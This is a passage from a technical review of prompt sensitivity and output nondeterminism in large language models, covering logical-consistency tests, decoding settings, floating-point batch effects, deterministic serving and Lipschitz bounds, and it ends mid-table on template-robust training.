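Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, avoided most scoring problems by allowing only the answers "Yes", "No" and "Cannot be determined". Their program could read every answer except five from Gemini 2.5 Flash. They built 350 families of questions, 50 for each of seven kinds of reasoning. Each family has a base question and four rewrites, for 1,750 questions in total.

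One base question says that the ground is wet if it is raining, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. The rewrites show the difference between superficial and logical changes:

- The passive version asks "Is the ground made wet?" Gu and Chen use passive voice as the control, because it changes the surface of the sentence and leaves the logic alone.
- The contrapositive version replaces the rule with "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining", which is logically equivalent.
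- The double negation asks "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?"
- The negation flip asks "Is the ground not wet?", so the correct answer changes from yes to no.

Some families use two other logical rewrites. One applies De Morgan's laws, under which "not both" means the same as "at least one is not". The other rewrites quantifiers, the words "all" and "some".

A family counts as consistent only if the model answers all five questions correctly. Five matching wrong answers would fail, although they would be consistent in the usual sense. The models answered the questions in April 2026, with temperature set to zero for all except o4-mini, which doesn't offer that setting. Each of the last three columns in the table covers the families that include a particular rewrite, and shows how often a model answered both the base question and that rewrite correctly.

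| Model | Base question | All five questions | Contrapositive | Double negation | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% | 84.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% | 94.5% | 92.3% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% | 93.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 92.8% | 93.1% | 94.0% |
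| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 95.9% | 96.0% | 94.3% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.7% |

If GPT-5.4-mini had answered each question correctly with an independent probability of 98.9%, it would have answered all five correctly in about 95% of families. It did so in 60.3%. Passive voice caused at most four failures in 300 families, while the contrapositive caused about 80 in 290.

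Whether these failures count as prompt sensitivity depends on what counts as the same question. A competent reader would agree that the contrapositive version has the same answer, but only after working it out, so the model could be failing at reasoning. The nested-negation families include a question about whether cats are mammals that contains three negations, and many people would have to read it twice. Nested-negation families make up 25 of the 47 families that GPT-5.4 failed without reasoning. English also makes the answers to negative questions ambiguous, since "no" to "Is the ground not wet?" can mean that it is wet or that it isn't. That ambiguity can't explain failures on the contrapositive version of the rain question, which ends with the same question as the original.

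### What reasoning changed

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini have a setting that makes them generate reasoning before they answer. Changing it from "none" to "high" raised GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency by 25 points. GPT-5.4's family consistency was unchanged, because large gains and losses cancelled out. Its consistency rose from 50% to 94% on nested negation and from 84% to 98% on conditional fallacies (for example, inferring that an animal is a dog because it is a mammal), but fell from 92% to 20% on quantifier questions. GPT-5.4 failed 47 families at each setting, but at "high", 40 of them were quantifier families.

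The cause was misplaced "Cannot be determined" answers. GPT-5.4 gave that answer to five of the 250 quantifier questions without reasoning and to 119 with reasoning. All 119 were wrong according to the answer key. However, logicians dispute some inferences of this kind. In traditional logic, "all unicorns have horns" implies that some unicorn has a horn, but in modern logic it doesn't, because there may be no unicorns. If any of the 50 families rely on such a step, "Cannot be determined" would be a defensible answer for them.

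Instructing the models to think step by step had almost no effect. It raised GPT-5.4-mini from 60.3% to 61.7% and left GPT-5.4 unchanged. The best result came from o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, before GPT-5.4, so newer models are not necessarily more consistent.

### Confident answers change less

According to Alkaeed's summary of *ProSA* (2024), models were more stable across prompts when they assigned higher probability to their output. One would expect this with deterministic decoding, because a rewording has to shift the probabilities further to change the answer. If a model gives "Canberra" 48% and "Sydney" 45%, moving two percentage points from "Canberra" to "Sydney" is enough, whereas a much larger shift is needed if it gives them 70% and 25%.

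This confidence differs from the confidence a model expresses in words. It also does not guarantee a stable answer, because a correlation does not give a confidence level above which no rewording can change the answer.

*ProSA* also found that larger models were more robust, which fits the results in *SCORE* but not those of Cao and colleagues. Part of this robustness may come from higher accuracy, because two correct answers to a multiple-choice question always match.

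In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) claim that prompts with better answers are also more stable. They had one model write ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, a second respond to the resulting 132,000 prompts, including the originals, and a third grade the responses from 1 to 100. Instructions with a higher average score tended to have a lower standard deviation across variants, a relationship they call a scaling law. A straight line explained 70% of the variation.

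Some of that relationship is arithmetic. If ten variants score 95 and one scores 30, the one low score reduces the average to 89 and raises the standard deviation to about 19. The scale also has a ceiling, so scores that average 95 can't vary as much as scores that average 70. Several of the variants also change the prompt's meaning, by adding unrelated background or deliberately introducing ambiguity. Xie and colleagues also built a tool that rewrites prompts with technical terms and explicit instructions, which reduced the variance by 40.7% on coding tasks. In one example, it turns "fix the code" into a request to debug against syntax standards, which is more precise but narrower than what the user asked for.

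### Evidence from newer models

The evidence on models newer than those Gu and Chen tested is mixed. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of practical decisions, included a rewording check. A typical prompt describes a healthy dog standing in five centimetres of water, next to an e-book reader that has just fallen in, and asks which the model would deal with first. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote all 285 prompts, and two other models rejected any rewrite that changed the meaning or the constraints, leaving 262 pairs of original and rewritten prompts.

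Li and colleagues compared how often four models chose the person or animal before and after rewording the prompts, with four responses per prompt. None of the changes was statistically significant. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the rate fell from 14.7% to 11.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 6.3 points to a rise of 0.3, which rules out a large shift in the average. For Jev 1.13, the interval ran from a drop of 22 points to a rise of 10, so the average could have shifted substantially in either direction. The choice has no correct answer, and the comparison covers only average rates, so individual decisions could have changed in both directions and cancelled out.

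In other recent checks, whether the results count as stable depends on how much change one tolerates. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rated 1,000 work tasks for exposure to automation under three rewordings of its instructions. The ratings stayed within one level of each other for 99.8% of the tasks, but fewer tasks kept exactly the same level. *AlienBench* (2026), a creative test in which models describe an alien creature, compared model rankings under six wordings. The rankings resembled each other more than chance would predict in 23 of 30 comparisons, although each model wrote only ten responses per wording.

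Large effects still occur, at least in small models. *AfriSyCo* (2026) tested whether models adopt an answer that the prompt endorses. Qwen3-8B chose the endorsed answer in 34 of 48 cases with the original prompt in Twi, a language spoken in Ghana, but in only 2 with a paraphrase. The scoring program could read all 48 pairs of answers, so extraction errors don't explain the difference, but the two Twi prompts may not have been equivalent.

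Swings of 50 points or more in average scores are the least certain of these findings. Most come from 2023 models and from scoring methods that can mark correct answers wrong. Hua and colleagues did not rerun the FormatSpread tasks, so we don't know how much of the 76-point spread was real. Changes in individual answers are much better established, because they still appear when people grade the answers. How common they are depends heavily on the questions and the rewrites. A superficial rewrite almost never caused GPT-5.4 to make an error on an easy logic question, but in 13% of families, each made up of a base question and four rewrites, it got at least one question wrong. Even o4-mini failed 11 of the 350 families, which rules out a universal guarantee over those 1,750 questions.

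## The same prompt run twice: decoding settings and hardware

The tests so far changed the prompt, but a model's answer can also change when the prompt stays the same. Some of that variation is deliberate, because the software picks tokens at random by default. The rest comes from rounding in the hardware's arithmetic, and in most systems it continues after random selection is turned off.

### Temperature, top-p and length limits

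A model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. Software turns the logits into probabilities with this formula, in which z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature:

`p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)`

The sum runs over all tokens, so the probabilities add up to 1. A low temperature widens the gaps between logits, which makes the most likely token even more likely, and a high temperature narrows them. Suppose only three tokens are possible after a question about Australia's capital: "Canberra" with a logit of 2.64, "Sydney" with 1.61 and "Melbourne" with 0.

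| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 11% | under 1% |
| 1 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 2 | 54% | 32% | 14% |

A temperature of zero would make the formula divide by zero, so software simply picks the most probable token every time at that setting. Researchers call this greedy decoding.

Lowering the temperature helps only if the correct token is already the most probable. If the model gave "Sydney" 50% and "Canberra" 45%, it would be right 45% of the time at temperature 1 and never at temperature zero. A tester who ran it only at zero would see a wrong answer and couldn't tell that the right one was almost as probable.

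Top-p removes unlikely tokens before the draw. The software keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p, then rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With top-p at 0.9 and temperature at 1, "Canberra" and "Sydney" together reach 95%, so "Melbourne" drops out and "Canberra" rises from 70% to 74%. At temperature 2, the first two reach 86%, so "Melbourne" stays in if the software applies temperature before top-p, as it usually does.

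A limit on response length stops the model after a set number of tokens, even if it has not reached an answer. This rarely matters when the answer is the name of a city, but a model that reasons for thousands of tokens may reach the limit before it answers, and a benchmark will normally mark the unfinished response wrong.

Users can't always control these settings. According to OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k (which keeps only the k most probable tokens).

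### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store a language model's numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits. Each addition rounds its result, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a sum of four numbers to illustrate how the order of addition comes to vary. When a request runs alone, the graphics processor (GPU) has idle cores, so it splits the sum between two of them and computes (a + b) + (c + d). When four requests run together, each core has a complete sum to compute and adds the numbers from left to right.

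Suppose a is 1000 and the other three numbers are each 4, on a machine that keeps three significant digits. When the request runs alone, the machine adds 1000 + 4, which rounds to 1000, and 4 + 4, which is 8. The sum of those results is 1008, which rounds to 1010. When the request runs in a group of four, the core adds the 4s to 1000 one at a time, and each sum rounds back to 1000, so the total is 1000. The exact answer is 1012.

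Servers process requests in groups, called batches, because it is much faster. The size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the service, so their requests can change the rounding in yours.

Researchers have disagreed about why the order of additions changes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute it to the way a GPU schedules its parallel work. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, rejects that explanation. The company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same bits every time. The operations that produce a model's output normally add numbers in a fixed order for a given batch size, but the batch size varies. The server would therefore produce the same outputs if it received all the same requests again, but an individual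 user controls only one of those requests.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

A rounding error changes the text only if two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run on the same question, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. Both runs used BF16, a common 16-bit number format accurate to only two or three decimal digits. The probabilities in the first run imply that the two logits were 0.125 apart, the smallest step BF16 can represent between 16 and 32. The two runs may therefore have differed by a single rounding step.

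Once one token changes, the model continues from a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then ran them again in batches of varying size and compared the first 512 tokens of each response. Typically hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some responses matched completely. In most responses, a second difference followed the first almost immediately.

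Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to a large open Qwen3 model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model produced 80 distinct completions of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

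Queens is part of New York City, so both versions are true and this first split had no effect on accuracy. Completions counted as distinct if their text differed at all, even by a comma, so we can't tell from the count how many of the 80 differed on a fact.

### How much accuracy can change

To measure the effect on scores, Yuan and colleagues ran four small models with greedy decoding on 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations. They describe this in the abstract as "up to 9% variation", which understates the spread, because 12 scores with that standard deviation must have a best and worst at least 17 points apart.

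The length of the model's response to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, with responses limited to 32,768 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't produce long reasoning, the figures were 1.71 points and 211 tokens. Rounding errors have more chances to change a token in a long response, and Yuan and colleagues also found that the two most likely tokens were often nearly tied in reasoning models.

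The small number of AIME problems exaggerates the swings in accuracy, because each problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500's 500 problems, the standard deviation of the same reasoning model's accuracy was 1.04 points. Yet over 90% of its MATH500 responses diverged at some point across the configurations. Most of those differences either did not change the final answer or cancelled out in the average.

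Computing in FP32, a 32-bit format, reduced the share of diverging responses on MATH500 from over 90% to 2.2% and the standard deviation on AIME to zero, but it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues built a compromise that stores the parameters in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and keeps divergence below 3.4%. Rounding errors can still change a token at higher precision, but this is much less likely.

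Anyone who only needs a reliable average can sample many responses instead. Yuan and colleagues averaged the reasoning model's AIME accuracy over repeated random runs in each of six configurations. The standard deviation across configurations was 1.7 points with 16 runs per configuration and 0.4 points with 64.

### Making the output repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab solves this by adding the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In the example above, the GPU would always compute (a + b) + (c + d), even when splitting the sum brings no benefit. Engineers call such a calculation batch-invariant. With batch-invariant calculations, all 1,000 completions about Feynman were identical.

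In a separate speed test, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote 1,000 responses of about 100 tokens. The standard software took 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a version with one improved component took 42 seconds, about 62% longer than the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a smaller slowdown of 34% for its own implementation.

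Other measurements are less favourable. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant calculation reduced the number of tokens a server produced per second by up to 74%. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second when running 11 requests together. When just one of the requests needed repeatable output, all 11 had to use the slower calculation, and the rate fell to 415.

Both teams propose faster methods, so they had a reason to test cases in which the existing one does badly. Gond and colleagues let the model write at full speed, recompute its tokens in groups of fixed size, and go back to the last matching token if they find a difference. More than half of the requests needed no such correction. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt by itself, then pad the batch with dummy entries to keep its size constant while the model writes. Their method produced 15% to 324% more tokens per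 second than batch-invariant calculation.

### What serving software offered in 2026

Anyone who runs an open model can use a deterministic mode in vLLM or SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for serving models. Both modes are off by default. The documentation page *Batch Invariance* describes the vLLM mode as a beta and lists the supported hardware and tested models.

Neither mode requires a temperature of zero. The random draws come from a formula that starts from a number called a seed, so the same seed produces the same draws. SGLang's deterministic mode uses the seed 42 unless the user chooses another. Different seeds give different responses, but each is reproducible.

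In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested both modes more strictly than a user would. They changed how the server processed a request, for example by varying the batch or splitting the prompt into pieces, and checked whether every bit of every logit stayed the same. On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed all 784 comparisons. SGLang's mode also passed all of them with one choice of attention software. With another, it failed 381 of the 384 comparisons between logits computed while writing a response and logits computed by reading the same text back.

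On Google's Gemma-3-4B, both modes failed some comparisons of every type, and vLLM's mode failed all 90 comparisons that split the prompt differently. vLLM's list of tested models includes Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3. Different logits don't always change the text, because the same token may still rank first.

Qin and colleagues then built a serving program, Vosti, and proved that it is deterministic. Under their definition, two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state for the random draws must get identical logits, bit for bit, at every position that both reach. The proof shows that the scheduling and storage of requests never change what goes into a calculation, and that each calculation performs the same operations in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. Vosti also passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It is faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode on the tasks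 they tested, but slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

This is a guarantee in the full technical sense, though it depends on the compiler working correctly, and it covers only a single GPU and a fixed configuration. It also doesn't ensure that the output is right. Qin and colleagues point out that a program whose logits are always zero would satisfy their definition.

Customers of a hosted model get much weaker assurances of repeatable output. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes its Chat Completions interface as non-deterministic by default and offers a seed for "(mostly) deterministic" outputs. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models, warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even with the same seed, and that higher limits on response length generally make responses less repeatable. The seed option may also be withdrawn. A user on OpenAI's forum reports in *Is the seed parameter getting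 deprecated?* that the company has marked the seed as deprecated in Chat Completions and left it out of its newer Responses interface.

### Choices made before anyone asks a question

A deterministic mode fixes how one set of parameters runs on one system, but the developer can change the parameters without changing the model's name.

Training also uses a random seed, separate from the one for picking tokens. It determines the model's random starting parameters and usually the order in which training goes through the text. If a developer trains twice on the same text with different seeds, the two models will have different parameters and may give different answers about facts that the text rarely mentions. A certificate for one model does not automatically cover the other, just as it does not automatically cover an updated version.

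Quantization stores the parameters with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so quantization rounds each parameter to the nearest one. If those values were 0.1 apart, 0.32 would become 0.3. The rounding is the same on every run, so a quantized model can be repeatable. But its computations differ slightly from the original's, so it can give a different answer where two tokens were nearly tied. The guarantees in Zhao et al. and Qin et al. don't cover changes of number format or hardware.

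A tester can keep a copy of an open model's exact files and software, but a hosted model can change without the customer doing anything. OpenAI returns a system fingerprint with each response, a code that identifies the configuration that produced the response. The fingerprint changes when the company updates the numerical configuration of its servers, which it says may happen a few times a year. A certificate could name the fingerprint it applies to, and a customer could stop relying on the certificate when the fingerprint changes. But OpenAI says responses may occasionally differ even when the seed, settings and fingerprint all match.

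A certificate about a model's answers holds only for the setup in which it was established. This includes certificates that bound the model's whole output distribution, because rounding and quantization change the probabilities the bound depends on. To be useful later, a certificate has to specify the model's parameters, number format, hardware and software version.

### Repeatable answers and robust answers

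A model is repeatable if the same prompt always gets the same answer, and robust if different wordings of a question always get the same answer. In the Canberra example, Vosti could settle one of the open questions, whether the model would give the same 20 answers on a second run. It would also reproduce "Sydney" twice and "Melbourne" once on every run.

A model can be robust to rewording without being repeatable. Suppose it gives "Canberra" a probability of 70%, "Sydney" 25% and "Melbourne" 5%, however the question is worded. At temperature 1, two runs of the same prompt would still agree only slightly more than half the time.

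Most of the paraphrase studies used greedy decoding on ordinary software, so batch effects could explain some of the changes they found, but probably very little of the change in short factual answers. The completions about Feynman were identical for the first 102 tokens, and the name of a city takes only a few. The comparison of reworded with repeated instructions in *JudgeSense* also supports this.

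Reasoning models are a harder case because they may write thousands of tokens before they answer. If a researcher runs two wordings once each on one of these models and gets different answers, either the wording or the rounding could be responsible. She can run each wording many times and compare how often each answer appears, or run each once on a deterministic system, where any difference in the answers must come from the prompt.

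## Why equal meaning does not produce equal output

Even on a deterministic system, two wordings of a question are different inputs. The model receives a sequence of tokens, and nothing in its architecture marks two sequences as having the same meaning. If both wordings produce the same answer, it is because training adjusted the parameters to make them do so.

### From a change of wording to a change in probability

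A language model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers (3,072 in Meta's Llama3.2-3B). Each of the network's layers in turn updates every token's vector, drawing on the vectors of earlier tokens. Researchers call a token's vector at a given layer a hidden state. After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state of the prompt's final token to compute the probability of each possible next token.

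Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the part of the network after a chosen layer as a mathematical function. The input is a hidden state h and the output is the log probability of a particular token, such as the correct answer. In logarithms, a difference of 1 means that one probability is about 2.7 times the other. Their derivation has four steps:

1. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning. The quantity of interest is the change in log probability, `Δ = log p(h₁) − log p(h₀)`.
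2. Close to h₀, a smooth function is almost a straight line, so `Δ = g · (h₁ − h₀) + remainder`. Here g is the gradient at h₀, which lists how fast the log probability changes as each number in the hidden state increases. The dot means multiplying each entry of g by the change in the matching number and adding up the results.
3. If h₀ and h₁ are close together, the remainder is small, and Liu and Chu drop it. This is a first-order approximation.
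4. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. So, approximately, `|Δ| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖`, or the length of the gradient (its norm) times the distance between the hidden states.

For example, if the gradient norm is 0.05 and the distance is 70, their product is 3.5, which corresponds to a factor of about 33. The approximate bound would allow an answer's probability to fall from 70% under one wording to about 2% under another.

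### How far apart the hidden states were

The distance of 70 was measured, but the gradient norm of 0.05 is only an illustration. Liu and Chu tested 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, all with about 4 billion parameters or fewer. They put 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks into 12 templates, and also used 500 open-ended instructions. On Llama3.2-3B with ARC-Challenge, the distance between hidden states grew from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient norm shrank, but the product of distance and gradient norm still rose across the layers, as it did in the other models.

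Liu and Chu contrast this with ResNet, an image classifier, which moved images of the same class closer together through most of its layers. They conclude that language models disperse equivalent prompts instead of clustering them, and that this explains prompt sensitivity.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. The ResNet vectors were first scaled to a length of 1, so no distance between them could exceed 2, and a distance of 70 can't be on the same scale. Hidden states in language models usually get longer from layer to layer, and doubling the length of two vectors doubles the distance between them even if their directions stay the same. The product of distance and gradient avoids this problem, because doubling the hidden states halves the gradient. But showing that a model fails to cluster equivalent prompts also requires knowing how far apart it places prompts with different meanings.

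The templates also complicate the result. Some of the 12 end with "Answer:", so the natural next token is a letter such as "B". Others end with the last answer option, so a model might start a new line or a sentence before giving its choice. The probability that "B" comes next can therefore differ greatly between templates even if the model would eventually choose the same option. This probably contributes to another of the study's findings, that in nine of the 11 models the template explained more of the variation in logits than the question did.

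Liu and Chu also found that typing errors in the prompt usually moved the hidden state furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by synonym replacements. A likely reason is that a typing error breaks a familiar word into different tokens, while a synonym leaves the rest of the prompt intact.

### What a large bound does and does not imply

The change could be as large as the upper bound of 3.5, but its actual size also depends on the direction of the difference between the hidden states. If that difference is perpendicular to the gradient, the first-order change is zero however far apart the states are. In 3,072 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.018. In the worked example, this would shrink the change from 3.5 to about 0.06, and the answer's probability would fall from 70% to about 66%. Real differences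 between prompts are not random directions, so the actual change could be much larger, and the bound alone is not enough to calculate it.

Liu and Chu found that on Qwen1.5-4B, the log probability of the correct option differed by 2.49 on average between equivalent prompts, a factor of about 12 in probability. They also infer a difference from the large bound, but a large bound doesn't imply one. Even a difference of the measured size may leave the same option ranked first.

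A small first-order bound wouldn't guarantee stability either. Suppose a model can answer only "Canberra" or "Sydney", and the logit of "Canberra" is 10 higher. The probability of "Canberra" is then 99.995%, and the gradient of its log probability with respect to the logit gap is about 0.00005. If a rewording moves the gap by 20, so that "Sydney" leads by 10, the first-order formula allows a change in log probability of only 0.0009. The true change is 10, about 11,000 times as large. The formula fails because the gradient at the starting point is a poor guide to the function that far away.

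Liu and Chu acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors and suggest adding second-order terms. That would make the estimate more accurate, but it would be a guarantee only if the remaining error were also bounded. One way to get a rigorous bound is to replace the gradient at h₀ with the largest gradient anywhere on the straight line between h₀ and h₁.

To test whether the distance causes the sensitivity, Liu and Chu copied the hidden state from one prompt into the run of an equivalent prompt, which made the distance zero at that layer. They then ran the rest of the network as usual. On Qwen1.5-4B with ARC-Challenge, the average difference in log probability fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they copied the state a quarter of the way through the network, to 1.06 halfway through, and to 0.73 at three quarters. The difference fell in all 11 models on all four multiple-choice benchmarks.

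This shows that the hidden state carries much of the effect of the wording. The larger effect in later layers is weaker evidence for the theory, because any network of this design would behave similarly. Copying the state after the last layer would eliminate the difference, since that state alone determines the probabilities. When the state is copied in an earlier layer, some difference remains because later layers also use the hidden states of the other tokens, which still differ. A bound based on a single hidden state in an early layer therefore leaves out part of the change.

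Copying states isn't a practical remedy for sensitivity. It requires running both prompts and choosing which one to copy from. If the chosen prompt leads to a wrong answer, copying its states will tend to make the other prompt's answer wrong too.

### Smoothness bounds and attention

Lipschitz continuity is a stricter notion of smoothness that involves no approximation. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if moving the input by any distance d changes the output by at most L × d, wherever the input starts. If a language model were proven to have a small L, its outputs for nearby inputs would be guaranteed to differ only slightly.

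Standard language models have no such constant for unrestricted inputs because of attention, the operation that lets each token's vector draw on the others. Attention multiplies the vectors of each pair of tokens to get a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that this operation is not Lipschitz. The proof uses a token whose vector is zero, which makes all its scores zero and gives every token equal weight. A small change to that vector shifts the weights, and the effect on the average grows with the variance of the other vectors, which has no limit.

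A simplified example with three tokens, each a single number, shows how fast this sensitivity grows. One token is 0. If the other two are 1 and −1, a small change to the zero token changes its output at a rate of 1. If they are 10 and −10, the rate is 67, and if they are 100 and −100, it is 6,667. Large enough values will make the rate exceed any proposed limit.

Real models have a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so their inputs are bounded. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) concludes from this that the lack of a global constant matters little in practice, because a finite constant exists for bounded inputs. But that constant may be far too large to use. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the known bounds grow with sequence length and the size of the inputs. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution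 Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) cites a bound that grows with the square root of the length, so quadrupling a prompt's length doubles the bound.

The constants of successive layers also multiply. A typical layer adds its result to its input, so if the added part has a constant of 1, the whole layer has a constant of up to 2. For 28 such layers, the combined bound is 2²⁸, or about 268 million. The true sensitivity may be far lower, but a guarantee has to use the proven bound.

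Researchers have tried to lower the constants. In *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025) derive a tighter bound that holds near a particular input and depends on how the attention weights are distributed. They also add a training penalty to keep the bound low. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) describes a modified architecture that is Lipschitz by design on bounded inputs. With the context fixed, its constant for changes to a token's own vector is 1. Rewording also changes the context, and the constant for those changes depends on the range of permitted inputs.

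Even a small constant would only partly solve the problem, because distance between vectors is a poor measure of difference in meaning. "Is the ground wet?" and "Is the ground not wet?" differ by one word and have opposite answers, while a contrapositive rewrite changes most of a sentence and leaves the answer the same. A model so smooth that one extra word could never change its answer would get negation wrong. Its output should stay the same after some changes and differ sharply after others of the same size. Verification methods therefore often start from a stated set of inputs that should all get the same answer, such as those produced by permitted word substitutions.

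### How the training text affects recall

Whether two wordings lead to the same answer depends on the model's parameters, and therefore on its training text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with facts that a model could not have learned from other text. They generated biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with six sentences that gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and city of work. A program assigned the facts at random, except that the city of work depended on the employer, so a model could not guess the answer from the person's name. Such guesses complicate tests such as LAMA.

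They trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on the biographies, then trained it further on questions about half the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They tested it on the same questions about the other half. To answer correctly, the model had to use what it had learned from the biographies.

| Training text for each person | Correct answers about the other half |
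|---|---|
| One biography, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One biography, sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five reworded biographies, fixed order | 41% |
| Five reworded biographies, each shuffled | 96.6% |

Trained on one biography per person, with the facts in a fixed order, the model memorised the text almost perfectly. It predicted the first token of each fact in a biography with over 99% accuracy. But it answered fewer than one in ten questions correctly. It did best on birth dates (33%), which always came straight after the name. Making the model over five times as large and training it on each biography 1,350 times did not solve the problem.

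To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read facts from the model's hidden states as it processed a biography. In the model trained on one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the word before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the preceding sentences rather than from the person's name. A question that contains only the name doesn't provide those sentences. In a model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier could identify all six facts almost perfectly before the model had read any of them.

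Changing the order of the sentences helped more than changing their wording (70% against 41%), though researchers often cite this work to show that varied phrasing helps. Mixing questions into the initial training also worked, without varied text. When Allen-Zhu and Li did this with questions about half the people, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6% with a single biography each.

These results also count against Liu and Chu's claim that, without clustering, language models can only learn each example individually. A model that learned only that way could not have answered 96.6% of questions about people it had never been asked about.

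The experiment shows that memorising a sentence is not enough for a model to answer questions about it. A developer who proves that a document was in the training data, or even that the model can recite it, has therefore not shown that the model can answer questions about its contents. The problem is probably worst for obscure facts, which may appear in only one source, whereas a fact such as a country's capital appears in thousands of sentences. The experiment used small models and only one question wording per fact, so it doesn't show whether rewording a question would have changed the answer.

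Older evidence shows that frequency affects more than recall of facts. In a 2023 study by McCoy and colleagues, GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when the answer was an improbable sequence of words. The probability of the input had a smaller effect. When GPT-4 encoded text into a cipher, accuracy was 21% for probable sentences and 11% for improbable ones. Rewording a question changes the input but not the correct output, so the smaller effect is the more relevant one here. These figures are out of date because current models are far more capable, and McCoy and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that would cause errors.

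### Training a model to ignore wording

If varied text helps a model use facts, varied instructions might make it less sensitive to prompts. Sadrieh compared several ways of doing this in a July 2026 master's thesis. He trained four models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on up to 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with tasks and templates they had not seen.

The simplest method mixes several templates for each question into the training data. A second method, PPCL, also penalises the model when its output probabilities differ between templates. A third, CoIN, trains the model to produce similar hidden states for the same question in different templates and dissimilar hidden states for different questions.

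Sadrieh's own method, Prompt-TIES, addresses a conflict he found in the training signal. Each template produces a gradient, which gives an adjustment for every parameter. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, at least two templates pushed in opposite directions on 57% of the parameters, and averaging the gradients lost about a fifth of their strength. Prompt-TIES discards the smallest 20% of the adjustments, picks the direction with the larger total for each parameter, and averages only the adjustments in that direction. For example, if one template pushes a parameter by +3 and another by −2, plain averaging gives +0.5, while Prompt-TIES gives +3.

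The table shows results for this Llama model on the unseen tasks. Scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 100. The variance measures how much a question's score changes between templates, using scores from 0 to 1. It covers only questions the model answered acceptably with at least one template.

| Training method | Variance between templates | Average score | Worst template | Best template |
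|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template (mean of three runs) | 0.128 | 48.2 | 27.8 | 60.4 |
| Mixed templates | 0.114 | 52.2 | 30.9 | 62.3 |
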